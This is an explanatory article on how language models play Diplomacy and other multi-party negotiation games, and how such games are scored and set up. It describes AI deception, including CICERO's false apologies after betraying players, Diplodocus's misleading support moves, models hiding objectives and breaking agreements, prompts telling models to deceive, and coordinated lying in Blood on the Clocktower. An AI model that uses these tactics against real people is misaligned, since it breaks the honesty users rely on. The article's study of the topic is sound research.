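# Language models in full-press Diplomacy and other multi-party negotiation games: setting up, scoring and interpreting the play

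## The game of Diplomacy and how language models came to play it

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer created it in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. Each player controls one country and spends most of the game talking to the other six. Players form alliances, plan joint attacks and eventually break their word. Programs have played versions of the game since the 1980s. In 2022, a program built around a language model, the kind of text-producing system behind today's chatbots, did well against people in the full game, including the conversation. Researchers have since had general-purpose language models play all seven countries to study how they bargain, cooperate and deceive when several parties want different things.

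### The rules

The seven countries, or powers, are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Each centre that a power holds supports one unit, an army or a fleet. Russia starts with four units and the other powers with three, which leaves twelve centres unowned at the start. A power that holds 18 centres after an autumn turn wins outright, which players call a solo. Otherwise the survivors agree to a draw, or play stops at a date set in advance.

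Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the current rulebook, divides each game year into a spring turn and an autumn turn. Each turn opens with negotiation, which lasts half an hour on the first turn and fifteen minutes on later ones. Players may say anything to anyone, openly or in another room. Each player then secretly writes one order per unit, and everybody reveals their orders together. The orders take effect simultaneously. After the autumn turn, the powers count their centres and add or remove units to match. The game uses no dice, and the only element of chance is the draw for countries at the start.

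A unit can hold, which means staying put, or move to a neighbouring province, which is an attack if another unit is there. It can instead support, giving up its own move to add its strength to another unit's move or defence. A fleet at sea can instead convoy an army from one coast to another.

Every unit has a strength of one, and if two equal forces compete for the same province, both stay where they were. An attacker therefore needs support from another unit to push out even a single defender. The supporting unit may belong to a different player, who doesn't need the attacker's permission. The support order must name the exact move, so an army that supports "Munich to Silesia" adds nothing if the army in Munich moves to Tyrolia instead.

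### One attack on Munich

Suppose a German army sits alone in Munich, a supply centre. France has an army next door in Burgundy, and Italy has one in Tyrolia, which also borders Munich. The French player orders the army in Burgundy to move to Munich, and the Italian player orders the army in Tyrolia to support that move. France attacks with a strength of two and Germany defends with one, so the French army enters Munich. The German army must retreat to a free neighbouring province or leave the board.

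If an Austrian army moves from Vienna to Tyrolia on the same turn, it fails to dislodge the Italian army there because the two are equally strong. But it still stops the French attack on Munich, because attacking a supporting unit cuts its support even when the attack fails. Without Italy's support, France attacks at one against one, and no unit moves.

However, an attack does not cut support if it comes from the province at which the support is aimed. The German army in Munich therefore cannot save itself by attacking Tyrolia, unless it is strong enough to drive the Italians out.

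| What the other players order | Attack on Munich | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy supports France; Germany holds | 2 | 1 | France enters Munich |
| The same, but Austria moves from Vienna to Tyrolia | 1 | 1 | Nobody moves |
| Italy supports France; Germany moves from Munich to Tyrolia | 2 | 1 | France enters Munich |
| Italy holds in Tyrolia and supports nobody | 1 | 1 | Nobody moves |
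| Italy supports the German army instead | 1 | 2 | Nobody moves |

France wrote the same order in all five rows. Whether it worked depended on the orders Italy, Austria and Germany wrote, which France could not see until the reveal. The French player could influence those orders only by talking beforehand, to get a promise of support from Italy and perhaps a promise from Austria to stay out of Tyrolia. Very little happens in Diplomacy without such promises because no player begins the game able to eliminate another, according to the publisher's two-page summary, Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules*.

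Agreements between players are not binding, even when written down. Because orders are simultaneous, players also can't wait to see whether the other side keeps its word before acting. If France offers to return a favor next spring, Italy has only another promise to rely on. In one of the rulebook's diagrams, a Russian player tells Germany that the army in Prussia will leave but orders it to hold, which blocks the German units lined up behind it.

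Players hold back from lying because others will remember it. Orders become public every turn, so a player who was cheated finds out within minutes, and Renegade Game Studios warns newcomers that a habitual liar ends up without allies. But this penalty comes late and only if somebody is able and willing to impose it, so a lie that wins the game outright goes unpunished.

### Cheap talk and mixed motives

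Game theorists call messages like these cheap talk, meaning that they are free to send and bind nobody. Rational players would ignore them if their interests were completely opposed, as in chess, where an opponent's advice about your next move is worthless. In Diplomacy, messages can be worth heeding because players have mixed motives, being partly allied and partly opposed. There are only 34 centres, so across the whole table one player's gain is another's loss, but any two players can gain together at the expense of a third. France and Italy, for example, both benefit from planning honestly against Munich until the turn when one of them would benefit more from attacking the other.

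Versions of Diplomacy differ only in the messages they allow. In full-press Diplomacy, players may send any message, in private or to everyone. In public press, every message goes to all players. No-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat, allows no messages. Comparing these versions can show how much communication affects play. Paquette, Lu and colleagues studied this in *No-Press Diplomacy* (2019), using more than 150,000 games between people, most of them from a website. They counted how often players supported another player's unit, and how often that support was effective, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without it.

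Human players supported other powers' units about equally often with and without private messages, in 14.4% and 14.7% of support orders. But this support was more often effective, meaning that it made a difference, with private messages (23.6%) than with public messages (12.1%) or no messages (7.7%). Paquette and colleagues interpret this as evidence that communication makes cooperation more effective, which fits earlier work on cheap talk.

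The direction of the difference is convincing, but its size is less so. Players chose which version to join, so the groups may differ in other ways, and the public-press figure rests on only 1,290 games. The silent games are also confounded because players who can't send messages use orders as signals. They signal friendship by supporting a neighbour's unit that nobody is attacking, or propose a draw by trying to convoy an army to Switzerland, which no unit may enter. Such supports count as ineffective even when they work as signals.

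### Programs that played in silence

The early programs followed hand-written rules, and those that negotiated used fixed codes for things like "peace" or "alliance". Researchers first applied machine learning to the no-press version, which removes the problem of language but is still hard. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a single turn offers between 10^21 and 10^64 legal combinations of orders. That is too many for a program to search the way a chess program searches moves.

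DipNet, the 2019 program by Paquette and colleagues, avoided the search by imitating human players. It is a neural network that takes in the board and the previous orders and predicts what a human player would order next. The researchers tested one copy against six copies of Albert, until then the strongest rule-based program. Seven equal players would each win at most one game in seven, about 14%, but DipNet won 28.9% of 208 games. When one Albert played six copies of DipNet, Albert won 5.8% of 278 games. Further training by self-play, in which copies of the program play each other and learn from the results, did not raise DipNet's overall rating.

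A year later, Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, overcame that obstacle. Their method starts with a network that imitates people and improves it in rounds. For a given position, the program samples a few candidate sets of orders for itself and a set of likely orders for the other six players. It plays each candidate against the same sample, uses a second network to estimate how good the resulting positions are, and keeps the candidate with the best average. This choice is an approximate best response, meaning the best available reply to what the others will probably do. The researchers then train the network to predict these choices and repeat the process.

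Three variants of this agent, each playing alone against six DipNets, scored between 19% and 26%. A lone DipNet scored between 0.8% and 2.3% against six of the new agents. Opponents built to exploit the agents could still beat them, and the strongest won 48% of its games against six copies of its target.

Diplomacy programs can mislead other players even without sending messages. *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's Diplomacy programs, of a game against Diplodocus, the company's 2022 agent for no-press play. Diplodocus, as Italy, entered an Austrian home centre early on, normally an act of war. It then built fleets, which posed little threat to landlocked Vienna, and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units when this had no tactical use. Zijlstra took these moves as an offer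 to cooperate, began to do so and left a gap in the defence. Diplodocus attacked through it at once. Without messages, Diplodocus made no false statement, and it is unclear whether the supports were a trick or part of an alliance that stopped being useful.

### CICERO

Meta's other 2022 program played with messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* why self-play alone would not be enough. In a purely competitive two-player game, a program with enough self-play can approach a strategy that no opponent beats on average. In a game with allies, it may instead learn habits that work with copies of itself but confuse people. One of their earlier agents was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but played poorly in games with several humans. The problem is worse for a program that has to talk, since it could develop a language that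 people don't understand.

CICERO has two main parts. A planner chooses actions, and a dialogue model writes the messages, taking the planned moves as part of its input.

The planner begins by predicting what the other players will do, given the board and the conversation so far. It assumes that each of them wants to do well but also plays roughly as people play. In symbols, each player maximises

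expected value − λ × (distance from human play)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and the human baseline comes from a network trained on real games and their messages. A large λ predicts a player who behaves as people usually do after such a conversation. A small λ predicts one who does whatever pays. This is also how CICERO handles possible lies. It has no lie detector at this stage. It weighs what people normally do after saying such a thing against whether this player would gain by doing something else.

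CICERO then picks the orders that do best against those predictions. It chooses its own orders with a very small λ (0.003), lower than the values it uses for the other players, so its orders are tied less closely to the conversation than the orders it predicts for them.

Bakhtin and colleagues use the term "intents" for the planned orders, both CICERO's own and those it tries to get its partner to play. The dialogue model is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small even then, which they trained on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. They automatically labelled those messages with the moves each one implied, so that the model learned to write text that matched a given plan. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with the partner's help, the model writes a request for support into Bulgaria. Experts who judged messages from 126 situations found 93% consistent with the program's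 plan, against 76% for a version that was given neither the plan nor the board. Filters removed messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or would hurt CICERO's position. The planner ran again each time CICERO sent or received a message, and at the deadline CICERO played its latest plan.

The dialogue model described the orders that the planner intended at that moment, so it never decided whether to lie. Bakhtin and colleagues call the result "largely honest", but the plan could change after a message was sent. Zijlstra also recalls, in the account by Dharna and colleagues, that when CICERO was about to stab another player, the filter for strategic harm rejected every honest candidate message, so CICERO sent nothing. In the next round it would often open with a false apology for having missed the other player's message, and this worked surprisingly well the first time.

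Between August and October 2022, CICERO played 40 games against 82 different people in an online league, under accounts that did not identify it as a program. League games stopped after the game year 1908. If nobody had won a solo by then, the players shared the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres each held, as Bakhtin and colleagues describe in their supplement. CICERO averaged 25.8% of the points and its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

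This is good evidence that a program can play Diplomacy with people without being detected. No message during the games suggested that a player believed they were dealing with an AI. But the league used a blitz format with five minutes of negotiation per turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped hide CICERO's mistakes. A league score also can't show how much of a player's success came from negotiation and how much from orders. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran new games with human players and concluded in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that CICERO relied more on strategy than on communication.

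### General models take the seats

CICERO could only play Diplomacy. Within three years, researchers were using models that had not been trained for the game, giving them the position as text and asking for messages and orders. In June 2025 the technology publication Every launched *AI Diplomacy*, a livestreamed contest among 18 general models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. That August, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harness (the software that connects a model to the game) that works with off-the-shelf models small enough to run on a home computer.

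The purpose had also changed. Meta's researchers wanted a program that could match people, and they designed it to be honest because they wanted it to win. Every wanted to know whether models sold as faithful assistants would keep their word while competing. Duffy and colleagues still rank models by score, but they also measure how reliably each model does what it told the others it would do, and which kinds of plea persuade an enemy. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) criticizes earlier work for looking mostly at how games ended, and uses the messages to compare the tactics of models with those of people.

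Some of this work uses simpler games instead of Diplomacy. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tests nine leading models in small games with fully specified payoffs, where they announce a move in public and then choose one in private. An observer knows in advance every chance to break a promise and who gains from it, but in Diplomacy has to work out both from the messages and the map.

The new experiments also gave up human opponents. CICERO scored 25.8% against 82 people, whereas language models hold every seat in the games that Every and Duffy and colleagues set up. If a model looks trustworthy or persuasive in those games, that is evidence only of how it deals with other models.

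## Choosing a negotiation game: what each one lets an observer see

A Diplomacy player has to find allies, judge their promises and plan moves in the same quarter of an hour. That makes the game interesting to watch but hard to interpret. If France's attack on Munich fails, it may be because Italy lied, Austria turned down a good offer or France misread the map, and the board looks the same in each case. Researchers who care mainly about one of these skills often choose or design a different game.

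Four alternatives cover most of the range of negotiation games. The oldest is LLM-Deliberation, a bargaining exercise about a building project, introduced in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023). *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has people and models fight over a small map while making private deals. In the *TradeWar* simulation (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), six countries negotiate tariffs, and the software carries out whatever they sign. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) sets models against each other at Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which an evil team hides among the good players.

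These games differ in five ways that affect what an observer can learn. The number of players determines how many relationships there are to follow: seven players form 21 pairs, while four form six. Games with fixed teams can't show how alliances form, because players don't choose their allies. If deals are binding, players can't break them, so the record shows how well players bargain but very little about whether they can be trusted. Hidden information gives players something to lie about, and because the software stores that information, an observer can check their claims against it. The more a game depends on spatial or numerical reasoning, the weaker a win is as evidence of negotiating skill.

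| Game | Players | Fixed teams? | Do deals bind? | What players can't see | Reasoning besides talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-press Diplomacy | 7 | No | No | Others' orders until the reveal; others' private talks | Heavy: 75 provinces, simultaneous orders |
| Cooperate to Compete | 4 | No | No | Others' objectives, distant territory, others' private talks | Moderate: 12 territories, dice |
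| LLM-Deliberation | 6 | No, but one party proposes and another has a veto | The final deal settles every score | Others' scores and minimum terms | Light: adding up points |
| TradeWar | 6 | No | Yes, once both sides sign and the software accepts | Others' targets, urgency and minimum terms | Fairly heavy: tariffs, supply, delayed effects |
| Blood on the Clocktower | 8 in one version for models | Yes, good and evil | No | Most players' roles and teams | Heavy: deduction from unreliable clues |

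The last column is a rough judgement, and a model that is weak at arithmetic might find LLM-Deliberation harder than the table suggests.

### A smaller war game with more talk

O'Neill and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to keep Diplomacy's shifting alliances but remove most of its tactics. They argue, citing Wongkamjan and colleagues' study of CICERO, that Diplomacy is so complex that planning ability matters more than dealing with other players. So they cut the board game *Risk* from 42 territories to 12. Ten form four regions, and the other two are "chokepoints" that control diagonal movement across the board. The territories have invented names, so models can recall less from their training about real places or the original game.

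Each of the four players has a secret objective to conquer two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. The four regions form only two such pairs, so at least two players always have the same objective. Revealing an objective tells the other players whether to treat that player as a rival, so players have a good reason to lie about their objectives.

On each turn, a player places two new troops, plus two more for every region it fully controls, and may then attack, move troops or open one negotiation. It can also support another player by sending up to two troops to that player's territory. O'Neill and colleagues added support so that players would have something concrete to offer each other. These troops come from a separate allowance that expires at the end of the turn and can't strengthen the giver's own territory, so the only drawback to giving them away is that a rival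 becomes stronger.

When a player opens a negotiation, the game pauses and the two sides exchange up to eight private messages. Either side can leave at any time, and no agreement is binding. In one game, the model playing Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, renewed the alliance, relied on Blue's support for several turns, and won on turn 17 by attacking Blue.

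Players see only the territories they hold or border, and only the actions that they start or that target them. This is a big change from Diplomacy, where orders are public. If Blue promises Yellow that it will attack Green on the far side of the map, Yellow may never find out whether Blue did it. The researcher can, because the software logs every move. The game is therefore good for counting broken promises but probably weaker for studying reputation, since many players don't know when a promise to them has been broken.

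### How people and models played it

Forty students and faculty members from Berkeley played 82 games, each against three models. The models came from a pool of six, from strong ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro to small ones such as GPT 4.1 Mini, and participants did not know which ones they faced. The researchers then ran games among models alone from the same 82 starting positions, once with randomly assigned models, whose average is the baseline, and once with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the player of interest.

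People won 41.5% of their games, compared with the 25% expected if all four players were equal. From the same positions, the average model won 22.0%, significantly less than people did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the human result. So the best models of early 2026 played this game about as well as university students who had read the rules but had no tactical coaching.

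| | People | Average model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of support given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Separate agreements per deal | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| Agreements kept (follow-through) | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
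| Negotiations with deception | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

O'Neill and colleagues give two figures for how often people closed a deal. The table uses the 83.5% from their results section, but their introduction and the detailed tables in their appendix give 73.5%. People closed fewer deals than the models on either figure, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The models seem very easy to deal with. They almost never walk away from a negotiation, and they usually take the first offer. They also promise their own troops to rivals about once in every two or three deals, compared with about once in 16 for people. People gave far fewer support promises than the average model but received slightly more. The models' readiness to agree looks like a habit from assistant training, where agreeing is usually the right thing to do, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

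The evidence that people are less reliable than models is weaker than O'Neill and colleagues suggest in their abstract, which calls humans "significantly less reliable partners". The gap in follow-through between people and the average model is under five percentage points and is not statistically significant (p = 0.43, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up in 43% of such experiments if there were no real difference). Only Gemini 3.1 Pro kept significantly more of its agreements than people did. The difference in counteroffers is borderline against the average model (p = 0.057) and clear against Gemini. People also played only against models, and they may keep their word more often to other people.

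Follow-through and deception measure different things. For follow-through, a model judge (GPT-5.2) lists the explicit commitments in a conversation, and a program checks them against later moves. For deception, the judge reads the transcript and the private reasons the player gave for its messages, then decides whether the player lied, misled or hid something important in bad faith. Human players recorded no private reasons, so they have no deception rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived more often than the average model but also kept more of its commitments.

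### What changed when the researchers changed the prompt

O'Neill and colleagues then altered one player at a time and compared it with the baseline over 162 starting positions. In one condition, the player could not negotiate. In the others, it received a sentence or two of extra advice to stay with a single partner, make more ambitious demands, ask for support, or use deception when necessary.

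| Change to one player | Games won | p, against baseline | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 22.2% | – | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | 0.013 | – | – |
| Single partner | 16.7% | 0.10 | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| Ambitious demands | 30.9% | 0.024 | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Ask for support | 30.9% | 0.041 | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 | 83.0% | 62.2% |

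The drop from 22.2% to 12.3% without negotiation is the best reason to use this game for studying talk. But the other three players could still negotiate among themselves, so the drop measures the disadvantage of being the only silent player. A silent player can't defend itself when the others agree to attack it. In no-press Diplomacy nobody can negotiate, so its results don't carry over to this case.

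Telling a player to deceive seems to help it win, but so does telling it to make ambitious demands. The player told to deceive won 53 of 162 games, and the player told to make ambitious demands won 50. The second prompt does not mention deception, yet it lowered follow-through almost as much. Three extra wins are weak evidence that lying is the better strategy. The evidence for each intervention is also modest, because none of the five has a p-value below 0.01, the threshold under the usual strict correction for multiple tests.

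The deception prompt quadrupled the rate of deception but cut follow-through by only eight points. Much of the deception the judge counted must therefore have taken forms other than broken agreements, such as hidden objectives or misleading arguments. Some of the increase may also come from the measurement, because a model told to deceive is more likely to mention deception in its private reasons, where the judge looks for it.

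These gains came against models that accept nearly every proposal. The same advice might achieve much less against people, who haggle more and concede less.

### Bargaining with secret scores

It is hard to say how good a deal was in a board game. In Diplomacy, for example, the value to France of Italy's support into Munich depends on everything that happens later. Bargaining exercises with scored preferences avoid this problem by giving every possible deal a score for each party.

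Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted their game from a role-play used to teach negotiation. Six parties discuss a project such as an airport. They have to settle five issues, such as location or funding, each with three to five options, giving 720 possible deals. Each party secretly values every option in points. A deal can earn it at most 100 points, and it refuses any deal below a secret minimum. One party proposes the project, and another, which provides the money, has a veto. The rest include allies, environmentalists and people whose lives the project would disturb.

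Bargaining is worthwhile here because the parties care most about different issues. Suppose a developer gets 30 points for a large building and 10 for lax environmental rules, while an environmental group gets 30 for strict rules and 10 for a small building. A small building under lax rules gives each side 10 points, while a large building under strict rules gives each side 30. Both deals look like fair compromises to an outsider, and only players who find out what the other side wants will know to choose the second. Negotiators call the improvement from the first deal to the second a joint gain.

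The models spoke in turn, 24 times in all, and the proposer then put forward a final deal. It passed if it met the minimum requirements of at least five parties, including the proposer and the party with the veto. About 55 of the 720 possible deals did. GPT-4, the strongest model the researchers tested in 2023, reached a passing deal in 81% of runs under its best prompt, and GPT-3.5 never got above 20%. When the researchers removed the instruction to work out what the other parties wanted, GPT-4 fell to 60%. The game was no longer hard by early 2025, when GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, reached 80% over ten runs.

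Abdelnabi and colleagues also included greedy and adversarial parties. A greedy party tried to maximise its own score while still wanting a deal. An adversarial party gained most if the talks collapsed, and it was told to isolate a target by pushing for deals that the target would hate and the other parties might like. It sometimes built a coalition against the target, and an observer can see this happening as the target's score falls from one proposal to the next.

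García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, tested whether the models need to negotiate at all. They had the proposer think alone, for one round or six, and then name a final deal without communicating with anyone. In many of the scenarios, it did about as well as six parties negotiating. The proposer can use the other parties' names and the public description of the issues to guess what they want, for example that the Environmental League wants to protect the environment.

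García and colleagues also point out that only the proposer makes a decision at the end. The other five never vote, because the software accepts for them whenever a deal meets their minimum. They can influence the result only by persuading the proposer, who often doesn't need their help.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the score to measure negotiation, but it can be fixed. The designer could give parties preferences that can't be guessed from their names, so that talking is the only way to learn them, and let each party vote for itself. The lone-proposer test takes few resources, and running it first would be sensible for any game of this type.

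### Deals that the software carries out

A deal that scores well on paper may be worth little if one party can't deliver. Kong and colleagues built TradeWar, published in October 2026, around this problem. Six invented countries trade goods for five simulated years, each with private import and export targets. Once a year they invite each other to talks, bargain in pairs for up to 50 rounds and decide whether to sign.

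The software translates a signed deal into specific terms, either a tariff or a share of the importer's purchases. It rejects impossible terms, such as those covering goods the two countries don't trade. It then puts the rest into effect, and neither side can back out.

Every deal affects countries that did not take part in it. Suppose an importer buys 50% of its machinery from one country, 30% from a second and 20% from a third, then signs a deal that raises the third country's share to 40%. The other two split the remaining 60% in proportion to their old shares, so they drop to 37.5% and 22.5%. The third country may also have promised more machinery than it can produce. If customers order 150 units from a country that can make 100, the software rations the supply, and customers with equal priority each get two thirds of their order.

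After 20 quarters each country receives an Economic Health Index from 0 to 100. Growth and the trade balance count for 20% each, and inflation, unemployment, export targets and import targets for 15% each. The designers chose these weights, and Kong and colleagues warn that different weights could change the agents' ranking.

The researchers compared five agents over 100 games. A language model with a simple prompt reached agreement in 75% of cases and scored 57.1. The researchers' own agent, TACTIC, which keeps notes on how earlier deals turned out and how its partners behaved, reached agreement in 85% and scored 68.8. Agreement rate and final score put all five agents in the same order, from a random player (15% and 38.4) to TACTIC, so the figures don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of deals. But agreement rate doesn't show the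 size of the differences in score. TACTIC agreed only five percentage points more often than the next best agent, which also had a memory, and scored 8.6 points higher.

It is easier to see why following a deal to its result matters by looking at single cases. In one run, a manufacturing country tried to sell more vehicles to a neighbour that wouldn't commit to a large increase. After a year of trading, the shortfall in its vehicle exports had fallen only from 18% of the target to 17%. In a later run, TACTIC used that experience to offer a smaller deal on machinery in return for a modest tariff cut. The neighbour signed, and the shortfall in machinery exports fell from 22% to 9%. An observer who read only the conversations would have struggled to tell which proposal was worth more.

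All the language-model agents in TradeWar ran on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Kong and colleagues designed the agent and the game together, and they acknowledge that the two may suit each other, since a game with delayed feedback favours an agent built to remember it.

### Fixed teams and secret roles

Patel's game, published in November 2026, is Blood on the Clocktower, which is about keeping a secret. It resembles Werewolf and Mafia, for which model contests already existed. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, for example, put GPT-5 first at Werewolf. At the start, each player learns its role and whether it is good or evil. Only the evil players know who their teammates are. Every day all the players vote on whom to execute, and every night the Demon, who leads the evil team, kills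 someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon in time.

Most roles have a power, often one that gives the player information. The evil team can corrupt some of that information, so players on the good team can't rely even on what they have learned themselves.

Patel ran 386 games in which copies of one model played the whole good team and copies of another played the whole evil team. Building the software and running the games cost about $20,000 in model fees, or at most about $52 per game. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came first. On Elo, the chess rating system, it was about 430 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 92% of games between the two.

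The evil teams coordinated well. In one game Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that gets clues about who is evil. A teammate whose power would keep working after its death privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The Demon did, and the good players executed the teammate. Another player, whose role was to learn the identity of executed players, then truthfully confirmed that the teammate had been evil. The players now trusted the Demon more than anyone else, and it survived and won.

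In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6. The good players had correctly identified the Demon, and one evil player knew it would become the new Demon if the old one died. It joined the accusers and argued that if the game continued after the execution, the group should next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. The claim was true, and the evil team wins if the Saint is executed. The Saint was sure the game was about to end and agreed.

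Both plots would be hard to study in Diplomacy, where an observer often has to guess what a player intended. Here the software records every role, so it can check any claim about one. A false claim isn't always a lie, though, because the rules sometimes give good players false information. For instance, the Fortune Teller can ask whether either of two players is the Demon, and the answer is always yes if one particular harmless player is among them. The Fortune Teller may then accuse that player in good faith.

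A single rating also doesn't show which side a model plays well. In *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a web-hosting company's blog post on Patel's results, Ariel Blanco (2026) writes that OpenAI's lead comes from the good side, where its models are more sceptical of isolated evidence, and that the OpenAI and Anthropic models are nearly level as liars. If that is right, the ranking mostly reflects how hard each model is to fool rather than how well it lies.

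Clocktower Radio, a separate project on the same game, reports win rates for good and evil separately, which shows differences that a combined rating can hide. According to its *How It Works*, every match consists of two games with the same roles and the teams swapped, so each model plays both sides. On its leaderboard in May 2026, the top two models had almost the same rating, 1747 for Kimi K2.6 and 1743 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. But Kimi won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo won 88% as good and only 58% as evil. These profiles are suggestive at best, because Kimi had played only 34 matches and MiMo 26, and the margins of error are about 100 points.

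### Matching the game to the question

A study of how alliances form needs a game in which players can choose and drop their partners, which leaves Diplomacy and Cooperate to Compete. O'Neill and colleagues measured this freedom by comparing whom a player talks to with whom it attacks. Their index is 1 if the two groups never overlap and falls towards 0 as a player treats everyone more alike. The average model scored 0.93, so it mostly treated each opponent as either a friend or an enemy and rarely switched. People (0.85) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.84) switched more readily, and they also negotiated with more of their opponents. Four players are enough for this kind of study, and a small map makes it cheaper to repeat. Diplomacy is the better choice if the question involves reputation, because all its players see who attacked whom.

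An observer can only test whether players keep their promises in a game that lets them break them. TradeWar is therefore unsuitable, except for detecting countries that agree to trade away more goods than they can produce. Cooperate to Compete provides a clear record of what players agreed and did, but not of how much a player stood to gain by cheating, and keeping a promise isn't evidence of honesty if the player had nothing to gain by breaking it. In the small games in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, that gain is known exactly. They suit a researcher who wants to know how large a temptation a model resists and doesn't need the players to have a long relationship.

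To measure joint gains, an observer needs a game that scores each party's preferences. The game García and colleagues used had only 720 possible deals, so they could list them all and check whether the one the models chose was Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other deal would have made one party better off without hurting another. They also measured how unequally the parties gained. Neither calculation is much use in ordinary Diplomacy, where the players divide a fixed 34 centres, but Welfare Diplomacy, a variant that rewards players for keeping fewer units than they could, lets everyone do better. For studying gains that depend on whether partners can deliver, TradeWar is a better fit than LLM-Deliberation.

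Clocktower is useful for studying concealment because the truth is recorded, and it also tests whether several players can keep to the same story. In Patel's games, however, each evil team consisted of copies of a single model. Copies may find it easy to guess one another's plans, so the results could overstate how well a mixed group of models would conspire. The secret objectives in Cooperate to Compete are better suited to studying how a model hides its aims from a partner it has chosen itself.

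## Turning the board into text and the model into a player

A language model takes in and returns text, so to play Diplomacy it needs a harness that describes each position in words, carries messages between the players and turns the model's replies into orders. Its builder must decide what information the model receives, what it retains and how to handle its mistakes, and some of these decisions change the results a great deal.

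Every's first version gave the models nearly raw game data, according to Duffy (2025) in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*. The team turned the map into tables of every territory, unit and possible move, which grew longer each turn. Games froze, and the models moved at random and often illegally. Sam Paech, a collaborator, then asked whether a person could play from that text. Nobody could, so the team rewrote it as plain summaries of who controlled what, which territories were connected and which moves mattered. They also gave the models a place to record what people keep in mind during a game, such as who their friends are.

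Duffy and colleagues' harness grew out of that work. They described it in August 2025 and published it through the AI conference AAAI in March 2026.

### One turn, step by step

The bottom layer is a game engine written by Paquette, the DipNet study's first author. It stores the position, applies the rules and works out the result when all the orders take effect at once.

The harness writes a description of the board from the engine's data. The description covers the date, the location of every unit, the owner of every supply centre, and past orders and their outcomes. It also includes a block of text for each territory where the player has a unit. For each block, the harness searches for the shortest routes to the nearest enemy units and to the nearest centres the player doesn't own. Armies and fleets need separate searches because an army can't cross water.

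Duffy and colleagues give the example of an Italian army in Venice. In paraphrase, the model reads:

- Venice is a coastal supply centre. You hold it and have an army there.
- Next to it are Tyrolia, which nobody controls, and Trieste, where Austria has a fleet.
- The nearest enemy units are the fleet in Trieste and an army in Vienna, which you can reach through Tyrolia and Bohemia.
- The nearest centres you don't control are Trieste, which is Austrian, and Tyrolia, which is free.

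This is much easier to use than a table of 75 provinces, but it contains two mistakes. Tyrolia is not a supply centre, and it borders Vienna directly, so the detour through Bohemia is unnecessary. The example may be a simplified illustration rather than real output. If errors like these reached a model, it might send an army to capture a centre that doesn't exist, and an observer would blame the model.

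A second example, of a Russian fleet in Sevastopol, has a subtler problem. The text lists a Turkish army in Constantinople as two moves away, across the Black Sea, and another in Smyrna as three moves away, but these are the distances for the Russian fleet. The Turkish armies have to come by land unless a fleet convoys them, which takes two moves from Smyrna and three from Constantinople. A model that reads the list as a ranking of threats will put the two armies in the wrong order.

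The harness then lists legal orders for each unit for the model to choose from. The list includes moves and supports for the player's own units but omits supports for other powers' units. The model is told of this omission in the prompt and has to work out those orders from the map. In the attack on Munich described earlier, the Italian player would therefore not find the order to support France's army from Burgundy on the list. The omission is odd in a game chosen for its alliances. A model that promises support and then fails to write the order correctly looks as if it has broken its word.

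Each player also has a private diary, a list of goals and a label for every other power: enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or ally. The model updates the labels after negotiating, and the harness includes them in later prompts. Researchers use the labels to measure how the players regard each other, but the labels may also influence play, since a model that reads "Turkey: enemy" every turn has a reason to keep treating Turkey as an enemy.

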